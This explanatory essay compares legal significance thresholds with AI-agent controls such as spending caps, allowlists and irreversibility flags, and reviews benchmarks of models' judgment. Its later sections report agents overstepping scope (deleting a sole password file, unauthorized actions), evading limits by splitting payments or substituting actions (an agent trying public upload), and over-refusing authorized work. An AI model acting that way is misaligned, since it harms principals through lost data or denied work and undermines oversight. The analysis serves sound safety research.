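| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | "Waive or modify" | Cancellation of student debt | $430 billion |
| *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) | "Regulate" and "importation" | Tariffs of any size on any import | $4 trillion in deficit reduction |

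Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, acknowledged in 2017 that no bright line defined a major question. The factors he listed were the money involved, the effect on the whole economy, the number of people affected and the attention from Congress and the public. Oh Lam (2024), in *Economic Significance in the Major Questions Doctrine*, sorts the economic facts in the cases under nine headings, including the number of companies affected, compliance costs and the degree of change to an industry. She also asks whether a rule with a large economic effect but hardly any political interest would count, which the phrase "economic and political significance" does not settle.

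Size alone would not have predicted the results. On the same day in January 2022, the Court blocked the workplace vaccine mandate and let stand another that covered about 10 million health workers. The health department had long set safety conditions for hospitals that take federal money, while the workplace safety agency had never adopted a public health measure of this kind.

Oh Lam contrasts these cases with the thresholds that the executive branch uses. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), a list kept by the White House office that reviews regulations, marks whether each proposal is "economically significant", meaning that it would have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. The student debt plan was 4,300 times that figure, although the comparison is rough because $430 billion was a total, not an annual amount. Spread over 30 years, it would still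 have been about 140 times the threshold.

The two thresholds differ partly because crossing them has different consequences. An agency whose rule is economically significant has to prepare a fuller analysis of costs and benefits, while an agency that loses a major questions case loses the power it claimed. People can tolerate a low threshold when the consequences of crossing it are minor. This matters for AI agents because crossing their threshold usually means the principal has to answer a question.

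The White House test is also not purely numerical. A rule can qualify without reaching $100 million if it would adversely affect "in a material way" the economy, a sector, jobs, public health or several other things. That standard was evidently added to cover rules that the dollar threshold would miss.

### A fixed figure: the REINS Act

The Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny Act, or REINS Act, would attach heavier consequences to the $100 million figure. Congress can already cancel a new regulation, but the regulation takes effect if Congress does nothing. Under the bill, a major rule could take effect only after Congress enacted a resolution approving it. Smaller rules would keep the present procedure, according to the U.S. Senate's copy of the *REINS Act*.

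The REINS bill takes its definition of a major rule from the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which covers rules with an annual effect of $100 million or more. The definition also covers rules that cause a major increase in prices or "significant adverse effects" on such things as employment or competition, so the bill, too, combines a numerical threshold with a standard. The $100 million threshold has not changed since 1996, while prices have roughly doubled, so a rule now reaches it with about half the real effect once needed.

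Sponsors have introduced the bill in every session of Congress since 2009. According to the National Taxpayers Union's *Who Signs Off on Major Rules?*, it regularly passes the House under Republican majorities but has never advanced in the Senate. Axios' *GOP faces tough road for rule-busting REINS Act* (2025) reported that senators voted 53 to 47 in February 2025 for a budget amendment to prepare the way for it. The budget law then passed without REINS language, according to E&E News' *GOP renews deregulation push despite megalaw loss*, and House Republicans put a version into their spending legislation for 2026. The threshold is not yet law. The House bill, introduced in January 2025, was still in committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 142 (119th) Bill Overview*.

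Federal agencies issue several dozen major rules in a typical year, and Congress would have to vote on each of them, including routine ones that nobody opposes. This is the office manager's problem with her $600 renewal on a larger scale, and a vote in Congress takes more time than her approval. Supporters see the votes as a way to make legislators accountable for regulation.

### A list of named powers

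The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states, approved the Uniform Power of Attorney Act in 2006, and most states have since enacted it. Section 201 lists acts that an agent (here, a human appointee) may perform only if the power of attorney "expressly grants" the authority. These acts include making a gift, changing who receives the principal's life insurance or pension, creating or amending a trust, and handing the job to somebody else. Even a power of attorney that grants authority to do everything the principal could do does not include the listed powers.

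Suppose an elderly woman signs such a document in favour of her nephew. He can sell her house, because selling real estate is among the general powers, but he cannot send her granddaughter a $50 birthday cheque. The drafters required express authority for acts that threaten her property and her plans for it, whatever the amount. A sale turns the house into money that still belongs to her, while a gift takes money away from her and a change of beneficiary redirects it after her death. The list still has a gap, because a nephew who sells the house far too cheaply can do more damage than many years of small gifts.

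The act's model form lists these powers in a separate section, with a warning that they could significantly reduce the principal's property. She must initial each one she wants to grant. This is the kind of formality Kennedy described, which makes her stop and think. Even if she initials the power to make gifts, the nephew may not normally give anything to himself, because he is not her spouse, ancestor or descendant. He also may not normally give any one person more in a year than the federal gift-tax exclusion, which is $19,000 in 2026. Participants in the babysitter survey also objected most strongly to an agent who spent the money on himself.

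### The ordinary course of business

Partnership law has moved from a list to a standard. The Uniform Partnership Act of 1914 listed several things a partner could not do without the others' consent, such as selling the firm's goodwill or submitting a claim against the firm to arbitration. The drafters who revised the act in the 1990s dropped the list. Their commentary called it archaic to require every partner's consent to arbitration in every case. Arbitration had become routine for many businesses.

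Under the revised act, a partner can bind the firm by an act that appears to carry on its business in the ordinary course. A majority of the partners settles disagreements about ordinary matters, and anything outside the ordinary course needs the consent of all the partners. What counts as ordinary depends on the firm's business. Selling a building, for example, needs every partner's consent at a bakery but may be ordinary business at a firm that trades in property.

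The "ordinary course" test therefore depends on a record of what the firm, and others like it, normally do. Roberts used similar evidence when he noted that no president had imposed tariffs under the emergency act, as did Barrett when she allowed for a babysitter who had taken such trips before. Relying on this record makes "ordinary course" narrower than "significant" and directs whoever applies the test to facts that others can check. However, a reckless practice may count as ordinary course if the firm has always followed it.

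### Litigation, misfit and predictability

An open-ended standard takes more litigation to apply than either of the other two forms. The tariff dispute went through two trial courts and an appeals court, where four judges dissented, before the Supreme Court decided it about a year after the first tariffs. Importers paid the duties in the meantime. Litigants had to argue about history, economics and the meaning of "regulate", and the decision still left unclear how large an action the next agency may take. It also left judges with a good deal of power.

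With a dollar threshold, people would argue about the estimate of a regulation's annual effect, because someone has to forecast that effect before the regulation exists. An agency that expects an effect just under the threshold, such as $95 million, has good reason to estimate carefully. A company that borrows the idea should apply it to amounts it can count, such as the total on a software invoice, where a threshold works much better.

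Disputes under a list tend to be narrower. Relatives may sue over whether the nephew made a gift when he sold the house to a friend at half its value, but they will not need to argue about whether $50 is significant. A bank clerk who sees no initials beside "make a gift" can refuse the transfer without judging the family's affairs. This predictability takes little effort to achieve because millions of people give similar powers to similar appointees, and Kaplow's analysis favours rules in those conditions. Partnerships vary much more, and a list that suited most of them in 1914 had become a nuisance by the 1990s.

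A list makes different mistakes from a threshold because it goes by the kind of act, not its size. The $100 million threshold covers large, harmless regulations and misses small ones that do a lot of damage, while Section 201 covers a birthday cheque and misses a disastrous sale. A list can include a kind of harm that has no price, if its author thinks of it. An entry for "deleting records" would have covered the database cancellation that the office manager's cap allowed.

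### Where AI agents differ

An AI agent can ask for authorization and may have an answer within seconds. A federal agency that wants clearer authority needs a bill to pass both chambers of Congress and, normally, the president's signature. A court ruling that an agency needs clear authorization therefore usually blocks the action for at least several years, which is why people litigate so fiercely over when that requirement applies. If an office agent is unsure whether a $30,000 contract is "significant", it can message the manager, and getting her decision may take less time than writing a precise definition of the word. This advantage disappears if the agent doesn't notice that the case is unclear.

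A vague test for when to ask permission is less useful when nobody is there to answer. A power of attorney commonly remains in force after the principal has lost the capacity to make decisions, so she has to settle the dangerous cases while she still can. A list that she initials is a sensible way to do so. An agent that works through the weekend while its manager is away faces a milder version of the same problem. Partners can usually consult each other, so a vague test does them less harm.

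Roberts defended the doctrine on two grounds, the separation of powers and a practical understanding of what legislators intend. The first does not apply to software, because an office manager has no constitutional reason to keep the power to sign contracts and can delegate it in a sentence. The argument about intent does apply, but the babysitter survey casts doubt on it.

The law can also use vague tests because it can punish people who misjudge them. A nephew who exceeds his authority may have to repay what his aunt lost, and he knows this when he decides whether to write the cheque. An AI agent has no money and nothing to lose, so its principal bears the loss unless she can recover it from the developer or someone else. Courts see only a tiny fraction of what human agents do, usually afterwards. Software can check every tool call before it runs, which makes a list or a threshold far easier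 to enforce against an AI agent than against a person.

Finally, an ordinary-course test depends on an established course of business. A bakery has its order books, and presidents had almost 50 years of practice under the emergency act. A newly installed AI agent has no history of its own, so whoever applies the test must rely on another, perhaps that of the employee who did the job before, and that employee may never have been asked to cancel a database.

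## What do spending caps, allowlists and irreversibility flags miss, and how are they evaded?

Spending caps, allowlists (lists of actions an agent may take without asking) and irreversibility flags all work on an agent's first day, because nobody has to know what is normal for the company before applying them. When the model proposes a tool call, an ordinary program checks it before it runs. The program compares an amount with $500, looks for the action on a list, or looks up a mark that someone attached to the tool. The same call always gets the same result, whatever the agent argues. But the program checks only the facts its author chose, and the office manager who wrote the $500 cap did not include whether a plan held customer records.

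### Spending caps and running totals

The manager's cap stops the harmless $600 renewal and lets the $400 database cancellation through. It also applies to each payment separately, so it doesn't limit the total. An agent could make ten payments of $450 and spend $4,500 without asking anyone. The usual remedy is a second, cumulative limit on spending over a given period or since the principal last approved a payment.

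European payment law limits both individual payments and series of payments that skip a security check. When a customer pays online, her bank must normally apply "strong customer authentication", which requires two independent kinds of evidence, such as a password and possession of her phone. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets the bank skip this step for an online payment of up to €30 if her online payments since the last check total no more than €100 or number no more than five. For contactless payments in shops, the figures are €50, €150 and five. The limit on each payment keeps any single loss small, and the limit on the series stops small losses from adding up to a large one.

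Even these figures need interpreting. The total and the count cover only previous payments, so on a literal reading a customer who has already spent exactly €100 can make one more payment of €30, for €130 in all. Under the count, a customer can make a sixth payment, and six payments of €30 come to €180. The European Banking Authority's *Application of the Low Value Transaction Limits* records a bank's question about whether the limits apply to a whole account or separately to each person who may use it, and whether card payments and bank transfers share one count. A company with three office agents must likewise decide whether a limit covers them together or separately. If each agent has its own limit of $500 a month, the company's real limit is $1,500.

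Running totals also cause needless questions. If the agent renews a series of $15 plans under a cumulative limit of $500, the 34th renewal would take the total to $510, so the agent has to ask the manager to approve a $15 charge. She can raise the limit, but then the agent can also spend more on things she would have refused.

Running totals are also a poor guide to commitments. Suppose the agent signs a three-year contract at $300 a month. The running total doesn't exceed the $500 cap until the second charge, but the company committed to $10,800 when the agent signed. If the total resets every month, these charges never exceed the cap.

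The European rules handle renewals better than the manager's cap does. A customer who sets up a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee authenticates once, and the later payments can go through without another check. Payments to anyone on a list of trusted payees she has created are also exempt. Under a similar arrangement, the office manager would approve the $600 renewal this year and not be asked again next year unless the vendor raised the price, even to $612.

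### A limit that the principal signs

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, applies these ideas to software. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, is now taking over its development. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says each payment should rest on proof of what the user approved, not on the agent's inference about it.

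In AP2, when the user will be away, her agent drafts an "open mandate", a document that lists the conditions for a purchase. These can include a range for the amount, a total budget, a list of allowed payees, and how often the agent may reuse the mandate. The user reads the document on a screen that no language model controls and signs it, for example with a fingerprint. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs a "closed mandate" for that purchase and sends both documents to the merchant and the payment companies, whose software compares them. AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so it requires ordinary code, not a language model, to do the checking.

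To check a budget, the software must also count every earlier payment under the same mandate. An agent that could present one mandate to several shops at once might overspend before any shop learned of the other payments. AP2 therefore forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the first. It also recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the task allows.

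One of AP2's example instructions is to buy two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Code can easily check the price, but "close to the main stage" fits none of the standard conditions, so someone would have to turn it into a list of acceptable tickets before the user signs. A merchant who is unsure can call the user back to confirm. Even a perfect payment mandate would not protect customer records.

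### Allowlists

An allowlist can cover actions that have no price. An agent allowed to "read invoices" and "cancel plans that nobody has opened for 90 days" cancels the $15 plan and asks about the $30,000 contract, as the manager would want. It also asks about the $600 renewal. The database is again the dangerous case, because the second entry lets the agent cancel it if no employee has logged in since spring, even if the company's billing system writes customer records to it every night.

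Software can enforce such a list at several points. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes one, an authorization engine that looks up recorded relationships between agents, people and files to decide, for example, whether an agent may view a document. The operating system can also enforce the list. *Permission Denied* (2026) tests coding agents under environment-wide limits on network access, files and administrator privileges. Any program the agent starts inherits these limits, so the agent can't get around them by starting another program. The agents often carried on until they ran out of time or produced a wrong solution, instead of stopping early, and the strictest limits made some tasks impossible.

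An allowlist that suits one user can be wrong for another. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a policy that lets an agent send passport details only to recognized airlines. The policy gets in the way of a traveller who books through a specialist agency, and it is too loose for one who never wants to share them.

The right allowlist also changes during a task. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a coding agent that must copy a timeout setting from one file to another. The agent needs the second file for one step, but a fixed allowlist leaves that file open for the whole run. The paper proposes a monitor that grants access when the step begins and withdraws it when the step ends. The office agent's permission to cancel unused plans could likewise remain after the spring clean that justified it has ended.

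The same tool call can be proper in one task and excessive in another. In an example from *SkillScope* (2026), an agent collects details about the computer it runs on and sends them out in a report. This is proper if the user asked for a report that included those details, but excessive if she asked only for an analysis of some code, because she never meant to share them.

### From tool names to consequences

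People think about consequences, such as losing data or spending money, but software identifies actions by tool name. A rule like "never delete anything" therefore can't work until someone determines which tools can delete things. Yan built a program that does this with a language model, which labels what each tool can do, such as deleting, sending or spending, based on the tool's name, description and input format. Whenever the agent calls a tool, the program applies the user's rule for that label.

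To test the model's labels, Yan drew 120 tools from a collection of 538 and deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people labelled every tool, and Yan used 20 of them to refine the model's instructions. On the other 100, the model matched the full set of human labels for 69% of the tools and got the main action right for 90%. Simpler methods did worse. For example, matching on words such as "delete" gave the full set for 43% of all 120 tools, against 72.5% for the model.

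Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending the model's low-confidence cases to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised the needless interruptions to 7%. This helped little because the model was usually confident when it was wrong, and only three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold.

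If an agent had 50 tools that could delete something, a 14% miss rate would leave seven of them outside the rule, and every call to those seven would go through. The rate for ordinary tools may be lower, since Yan chose hard ones, but Yan did not test tools with misleading descriptions. Yan concluded that the labelling was not reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

The labels were also unstable. Yan had the model label ten difficult tools ten times each, and five received different action labels on different runs. Ten clear-cut tools received the same labels every time. Which difficult tools a "never" rule covers can therefore depend on the labeling run, even though the user set the rule in advance.

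Labels also need a default for actions that fit none of them. In Yan's simulated day, five of the 18 actions fell outside the four categories and ran automatically. The separate labelling program asks the user when no rule applies, which is safer but produces more questions.

### Flags for irreversible steps

An irreversibility flag can cover the database cancellation, which the spending cap and the allowlist both allow. If the developer of the "cancel subscription" tool marked it as destructive, the agent has to ask before cancelling the database, but it also has to ask before cancelling the $15 plan.

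| Action | What the manager wants | $500 cap | Allowlist | Destructive flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel an unused $15 plan | Go ahead | Go ahead | Go ahead | Ask |
| Renew last year's plan for $600 | Go ahead | Ask | Ask | Go ahead |
| Cancel the $400 database plan | Ask | Go ahead | Go ahead | Ask |
| Sign a three-year, $30,000 contract | Ask | Ask | Ask | Go ahead |

The table assumes that the payment and signing tools are not marked destructive. In this example, the flag and the cap give opposite results for all four actions, and each is right about two. Combining all three designs doesn't help. If the agent asks whenever any one of them requires it, the manager gets four questions, two of them needless. If it asks only when all three require it, it never asks, and it erases the customer records and signs the contract.

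Flagging individual calls could be more precise, but then someone has to work out whether each call is reversible. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives two examples. Resetting a project to its last saved version is harmless unless the programmer has unsaved work, which the reset destroys. Publishing code to the team's private repository is routine, but publishing it to a public one is a leak. The classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions now receives the project's current status before it judges a reset, and it checks where published code is going.

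Whether an action can be undone may also depend on time. If the database vendor erases a cancelled customer's data after 30 days, the manager can recover it only if she finds out before then, and she may be on leave. The agent can delete a public announcement an hour after posting it, but it can't make people forget what they read, so whether deletion undoes the post depends on who saw it.

Whoever writes an irreversibility flag has to decide how strictly to define "irreversible." If the word covers anything that leaves a lasting trace, the agent must ask before every email. If it covers only things that nobody could ever restore, the agent can make almost any deletion with a backup somewhere without asking, including one that would take the company a week to repair. Any definition between the two requires somebody to decide how much trouble is acceptable.

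An irreversibility flag also has to stop the action, because evidence from coding agents suggests that warning the model does little. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five agent-model combinations on instructions that omitted important details. Cues about how much an action could affect barely reduced the agents' readiness to act, and between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary.

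### Splitting and the law on structuring

American banking law has dealt for decades with people who stay just below a fixed threshold. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its regulations, banks must report cash deposits and withdrawals of more than $10,000. A customer with $25,000 in cash could try to avoid a report by dividing it into three deposits. The regulations first counter this by requiring a bank to add together cash transactions made in one day if it knows they are for the same person. But she can spread the deposits over three days, and she could get around a longer window by spreading them out further.

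In 1986 Congress made it a crime to break up transactions "for the purpose of evading" the report, an offence known as structuring. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 every Friday commits no offence if that is what the shop takes in, but she does if she is holding money back to avoid the report. The law kept its reporting threshold and covered the gap with a standard that depends on why the person acted, not on an amount.

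Courts then had to decide what a person must have known to be guilty. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler with a large debt to a Nevada casino learned that it would have to report a cash payment above $10,000. He went from bank to bank buying cashier's checks, each for less than that amount. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved he knew it was illegal to split up transactions to avoid a report. Congress removed that requirement later that year.

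The purpose test also caught people the law was not aimed at. In 2013 the Internal Revenue Service seized nearly $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a restaurant in Iowa and deposited its takings in amounts below $10,000. She said she thought smaller deposits saved the bank paperwork. The money was legitimate, and the government eventually returned it. In 2014 the agency announced that it would generally stop seizing legally earned money in such cases.

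Software can add up an agent's payments to the same vendor over a month and apply the spending cap to the total, which would cover a $600 renewal paid in two instalments. A rule against splitting payments to evade the cap is harder to apply to agents, because an agent may split a payment without anything a court would recognise as a purpose of evading. A better test is whether the agent's principal would regard the payments as one purchase. That test is still a standard that someone has to apply, because two payments to one vendor may be for different things.

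### Substitution

An agent can also reach the same result through a different action that no rule covers. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site before a classifier blocked the attempt. A rule about the internal drive would not have covered the second action, and a rule against public posting would have worked only if someone had thought of it beforehand.

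General-purpose tools make substitution easy. If an agent may run any program, banning the "delete file" tool achieves little, because a program can delete files too. Rules work better when they restrict effects, so that nothing the agent runs can alter certain files or send data outside the company. The operating-system limits in *Permission Denied* work this way, as does withholding a password or access key. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can't misuse a credential it never received. This protection should hold up as models improve, whereas a list of forbidden commands may not.

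Withholding powerful tools from agents matters partly because agents tend to use them when they don't need to. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a less powerful tool would have done the job. Six of the agents chose a more powerful one more than 30% of the time.

### How users undo their own limits

Users may remove the limits that protect them. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting it run some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) without asking. It reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows any shell command too.

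Anthropic does not say explicitly whether those two percentages are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. The first is the more natural reading, and it would mean that almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. On the second reading, just under half did. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The share of users with a shell rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

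These figures come from an announcement promoting an automated alternative to permission prompts, so Anthropic had a reason to show that the old system was failing. The figures also don't show where the users were working, and a programmer who allows every command on a disposable test machine may be sensible. Still, the figures fit the older research that Michael and Roesner cite, in which people grant too much when prompts overwhelm them.

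A limit that produces many needless questions gives people a reason to loosen or remove it. In the office example, each needless question costs the manager a few dollars of her time. If she gets tired of them and raises the cap to $50,000, it no longer protects her against the $30,000 contract.

European payment law requires a deliberate step to loosen a limit. A customer can put a payee on a trusted list and avoid many routine checks, but her bank must authenticate her when she adds or changes an entry. A "don't ask again" button also replaces many prompts with one decision, but the user makes that decision in the middle of a task, when she most wants to dismiss the prompt.

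### Would more detailed rules close the gaps?

Kaplow would say most of these gaps exist because the rules are too simple, and the manager's improved rule, which covered renewals and customer data, did handle all four subscriptions. But detailed rules can require many settings. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes five kinds of limits: which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs a given tool, what the call may contain, how much data comes back, and what the agent may pass on to other agents. An office agent with 30 tools would then need up to 150 settings, before any exceptions.

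These rules take work to write. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of coding agents, includes a system that checks each tool call against detailed policies, and the researchers had to write its file permissions by hand for each type of task. That is manageable for the few task types in an experiment, but an office agent may get a new kind of task every day.

Least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the access its job requires, dates from the 1970s. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture* argues that companies settled for permissions by job title only because nobody could reset an employee's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions each time. If it does this well, the main obstacle to detailed permissions disappears.

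Models have so far been uneven at writing permission policies for agents. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Z. Yan, Weng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models 120 realistic tasks and asked them to write a policy for each, stating which files an agent could read, change or run. They compared the policies with human-reviewed labels and tested whether each policy allowed the task to succeed and whether it allowed an attack to succeed. Leading models often left out permissions the task needed while granting others that were unnecessary or sensitive. A single policy could therefore be both over-inclusive and under-inclusive, so making it stricter or looser overall would not fix it.

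Giving the models more time to reason didn't help either. Each made its own kind of mistake more consistently, with some granting too much and others too little. Dividing the job in two worked better. The model first worked through the task to list everything it might need, then checked each entry and removed what it couldn't justify. This made attacks less successful for every model tested, and raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict.

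*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) observes that a task can have several smallest sets of permissions, none of which contains another. Even a model that made no mistakes would then have to choose between them, and more detail wouldn't settle the choice. For instance, the office agent could find out which subscriptions people use by reading either the vendors' usage reports or the employees' login records, and neither permission includes the other. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access, which means the manager has to answer a question again.

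None of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed fully achieved three goals: sparing users effort, defining permissions formally, and enforcing them without relying on AI or chance. They note that strict enforcement requires precise specifications, so a system that is easy for the user usually leaves a model to fill in the details.

Some details are still easy to get and worth using in rules. A program can check a payment's amount, its payee and the destination of an upload at the moment of the call, and a rule that uses them will apply many times. But the invoice and the vendor's cancellation tool may not show whether a subscription holds customer records, and the manager can write a rule about that only if she already knows.

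## How predictable is an AI model's own judgment that an action is significant?

When no cap, list or flag covers an action, the model has to judge for itself whether to ask. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, an agent works within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user, which can cover the sub-goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must check in. Where the agreement leaves something open, OpenAI expects the model to consider how harmful and how reversible the side effects might be and whether the user would object. OpenAI sets no numeric threshold for any of these. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tells the model to avoid needless stops on long tasks but to take special care over destructive actions, because the moment before one is usually when a pause for confirmation is worth the delay.

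Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules. In its constitution, it acknowledges that rules are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to spot, don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make a model harder to manipulate. But rules can't cover every situation, and following them rigidly where they no longer serve their purpose leads to bad results. Anthropic also worries that training a model on a narrow rule may teach it something broader and worse, such as a habit of protecting itself at the user's expense, a risk with no obvious counterpart in law. It still favours firm rules where errors would have severe consequences or where the model's judgment may not be reliable enough. Researchers have begun to test how reliable that judgment is.

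### Ten models and three students

In Pochampally's DelegationBench, a model sees an instruction, a little context and one proposed tool call, and chooses one of four responses. Three students labelled the 156 scenarios with the same four responses, and at least two of them agreed on 149. Pochampally gave each scenario to ten models five times and compared their answers with the students' majority choices.

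The models agreed with the students between 50.6% and 73.4% of the time. Always acting would have scored 46.3%, and always asking permission 47.7%. When Pochampally compared each student with the other two, they agreed on 73.8% to 79.8% of scenarios. The best model therefore agreed with the students almost as often as they agreed with each other, while the worst did little better than always giving the same answer.

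The models differed most in how often they under-asked. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite acted in 20.2% of the cases where the students would not have, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 54.8%. All ten held back at similar rates, between 19.4% and 29.0% of the cases where the students would have acted. An office that switched models without changing its instructions could see under-asking more than double on scenarios like these.

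Agreement scores can also make a model's judgment look better than it is. To show this, Pochampally wrote a deliberately crude rule after seeing the scenarios. Under this rule, an agent asks for a fact if the text contains one of 15 phrases that suggest missing information, asks permission if one of 14 risky words appears outside the instruction, and otherwise acts. The rule matched the students' choices on 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models.

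The crude rule did badly on a different measure. DelegationBench includes 48 matched pairs of scenarios meant to differ in only one feature, such as whether a deletion is permanent. The rule's answer changed in only 9 of them. The models' rates of acting moved in the intended direction in 45.8% to 70.8% of pairs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which agreed with the students most often, did not change its rate of acting in any of the 12 pairs about how serious a mistake would be. A manager who tested it on a few dozen ordinary cases might be satisfied and only later find that it treats small and large risks alike.

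Making an action irreversible lowered one model's rate of acting by 16.7 percentage points and another's by 63.3. Higher stakes lowered the rate by between 0 and 65 points, depending on the model. Whether other people would see the result made little difference to any model, although a message that the whole company has read is hard to take back. These estimates are rough, because each feature was tested with only three families of scenarios, and 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes and reversibility also changed something else. Without those pairs, the estimated effect of higher stakes falls from 41.7 points to 12 for GPT-5.6 Sol and rises to 100 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Even so, a principal who writes "ask before anything significant" gets whatever weighting her model applies to these features.

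### When nobody asked for the action

Whether the user had requested the action mattered most, and this is the difference between the two calendar instructions. When the instruction no longer requested the action, every model's rate of acting fell by 78.3 to 100 percentage points. The students' votes for acting fell much less, from 80.6% to 52.8%, and in 8 of the 12 unrequested cases most students still voted to act.

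The models therefore treated "nobody asked for this" almost as a fixed rule, while the students weighed it with other considerations. Most people in the babysitter survey likewise thought that an unmentioned trip to an amusement park still followed the parent's instruction. By the standard of both groups, the models' rule is over-inclusive, as rules tend to be.

A manager may still prefer the line the models draw, because she can work out in advance what it requires. But Pochampally's scope pairs are clear cases, in which the instruction either requests the action or asks for something narrower. "Get our software subscriptions under control" arguably covers cancelling a database, so a model that takes only requested actions would still have to decide whether this one was requested.

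### Judging an action and taking it

Pochampally also gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with 15 simulated tools. The models no longer saw a proposed action, and they could ask the user a question at any point. Every model asked less often than it had when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgments but only 4.2% of the tasks, and Gemini 3.6 Flash went from 40.0% to 6.7%.

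The experiment does not show why. The models had to construct their own actions and answer in a different format, and nothing in the task mentioned permission. The last difference seems a likely cause, since asking whether an action should go ahead already raises the question of permission, whereas an agent working on a task has to think of it unprompted.

Each model still tended to call the tool more often in the scenarios where its judgments leaned more towards acting. But the models ranked differently on judgments than on behaviour, so a buyer can't choose between two agents by comparing their answers to a questionnaire.

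How often a model acts also depends on how the question is worded. Pochampally put the same 48 scenarios to each model in five forms, including a menu of options, a version worded like a policy and an open-ended question. The action rate of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, changed by up to 52.5 points from one form to another. The largest change for Claude Opus 4.8 was 4.2 points. The form with the largest effect differed between models. A developer who shortens the instructions for a permission check may therefore unintentionally change what the check requires.

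### Going beyond the instruction

Coding agents can take actions nobody requested, even on harmless tasks. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four agent products with six underlying models on 500 such tasks, for about 7,500 runs. They counted the runs in which an agent acted outside the task's scope. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four products deleted the passwords.

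The researchers prepared two versions of each task, identical except that one stated what the user had authorized. Claude Code never overstepped in the paired tasks when that statement was included, but it overstepped in 17.1% of them when the statement was removed. In the other combinations they compared, removing the statement raised the rate by between 11.9 and 17.2 percentage points.

The software around the model mattered even more. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, while OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product that ran it. A principal who knows only which model her agent uses therefore has little basis for predicting how often it will overstep.

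Qu and colleagues included a task only if a scripted reckless agent would do more damage on it than a scripted cautious one, so their rates don't estimate how often everyday jobs go wrong. *SNARE* (2026) is a benchmark that generates tasks designed to provoke such behaviour, and 19.51% of them did, so that rate doesn't estimate everyday failures either.

AuthorizationBench, an anonymous benchmark from 2026, turned 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority into 286 tasks that an agent can carry out, according to Pochampally. Agents built on four models acted without authorization in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. They did so more often under ordinary pressure than when an attacker had planted instructions for them to find, which fits the worry that the drive to finish a task distorts an agent's judgment of what it may do. Agents that asked the user first overstepped less often.

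### Holding back authorized work

*SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) counts both how often models proceed when they should hold and how often they hold when they should proceed. A test that counted only the first error would give a perfect score to an agent that never acted. The benchmark contains 106 descriptions of an agent about to take a consequential step at work, many of them based on public incidents. The model reads the request, the proposed action and the evidence, then decides whether to proceed or hold. The answer key marks 56 cases as proceed and 50 as hold. Across 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, models wrongly held 28.1% of the time and wrongly proceeded 1.0% of the time.

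Thirteen scenarios each imitate a well-known failure but reverse the facts. The models were right on 63.8% of these, compared with 98.5% of the incident scenarios. One pair is based on Robodebt, an Australian scheme that unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients on the basis of averaged income. In the incident version, an agent is about to send 12,400 debt notices using a method that a legal check has found unlawful, and all 30 combinations held the notices. In the reversed version, the agent has one notice to send, with signed confirmation of the legal authority, the recipient's eligibility and due process, and 24 of the 30 still held it. In another reversed scenario, all 30 refused a credit-limit increase that had passed its fairness checks.

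The answer key is open to dispute, which weakens the conclusion that the models were reacting to a resemblance. The majority view of three independent raters matched the key on 87.7% of the scenarios. Using the raters' majority as the key raises the rate of wrongly held actions to 41.1% but shrinks the gap between incidents and reversals from 34.6 points to about 4. The prompt may also have contributed, because it instructed every model to ask only when an action was "materially risky" and listed external, sensitive and costly actions as examples. A credit-limit increase is arguably all three, so a model that held it may have been following its instructions.

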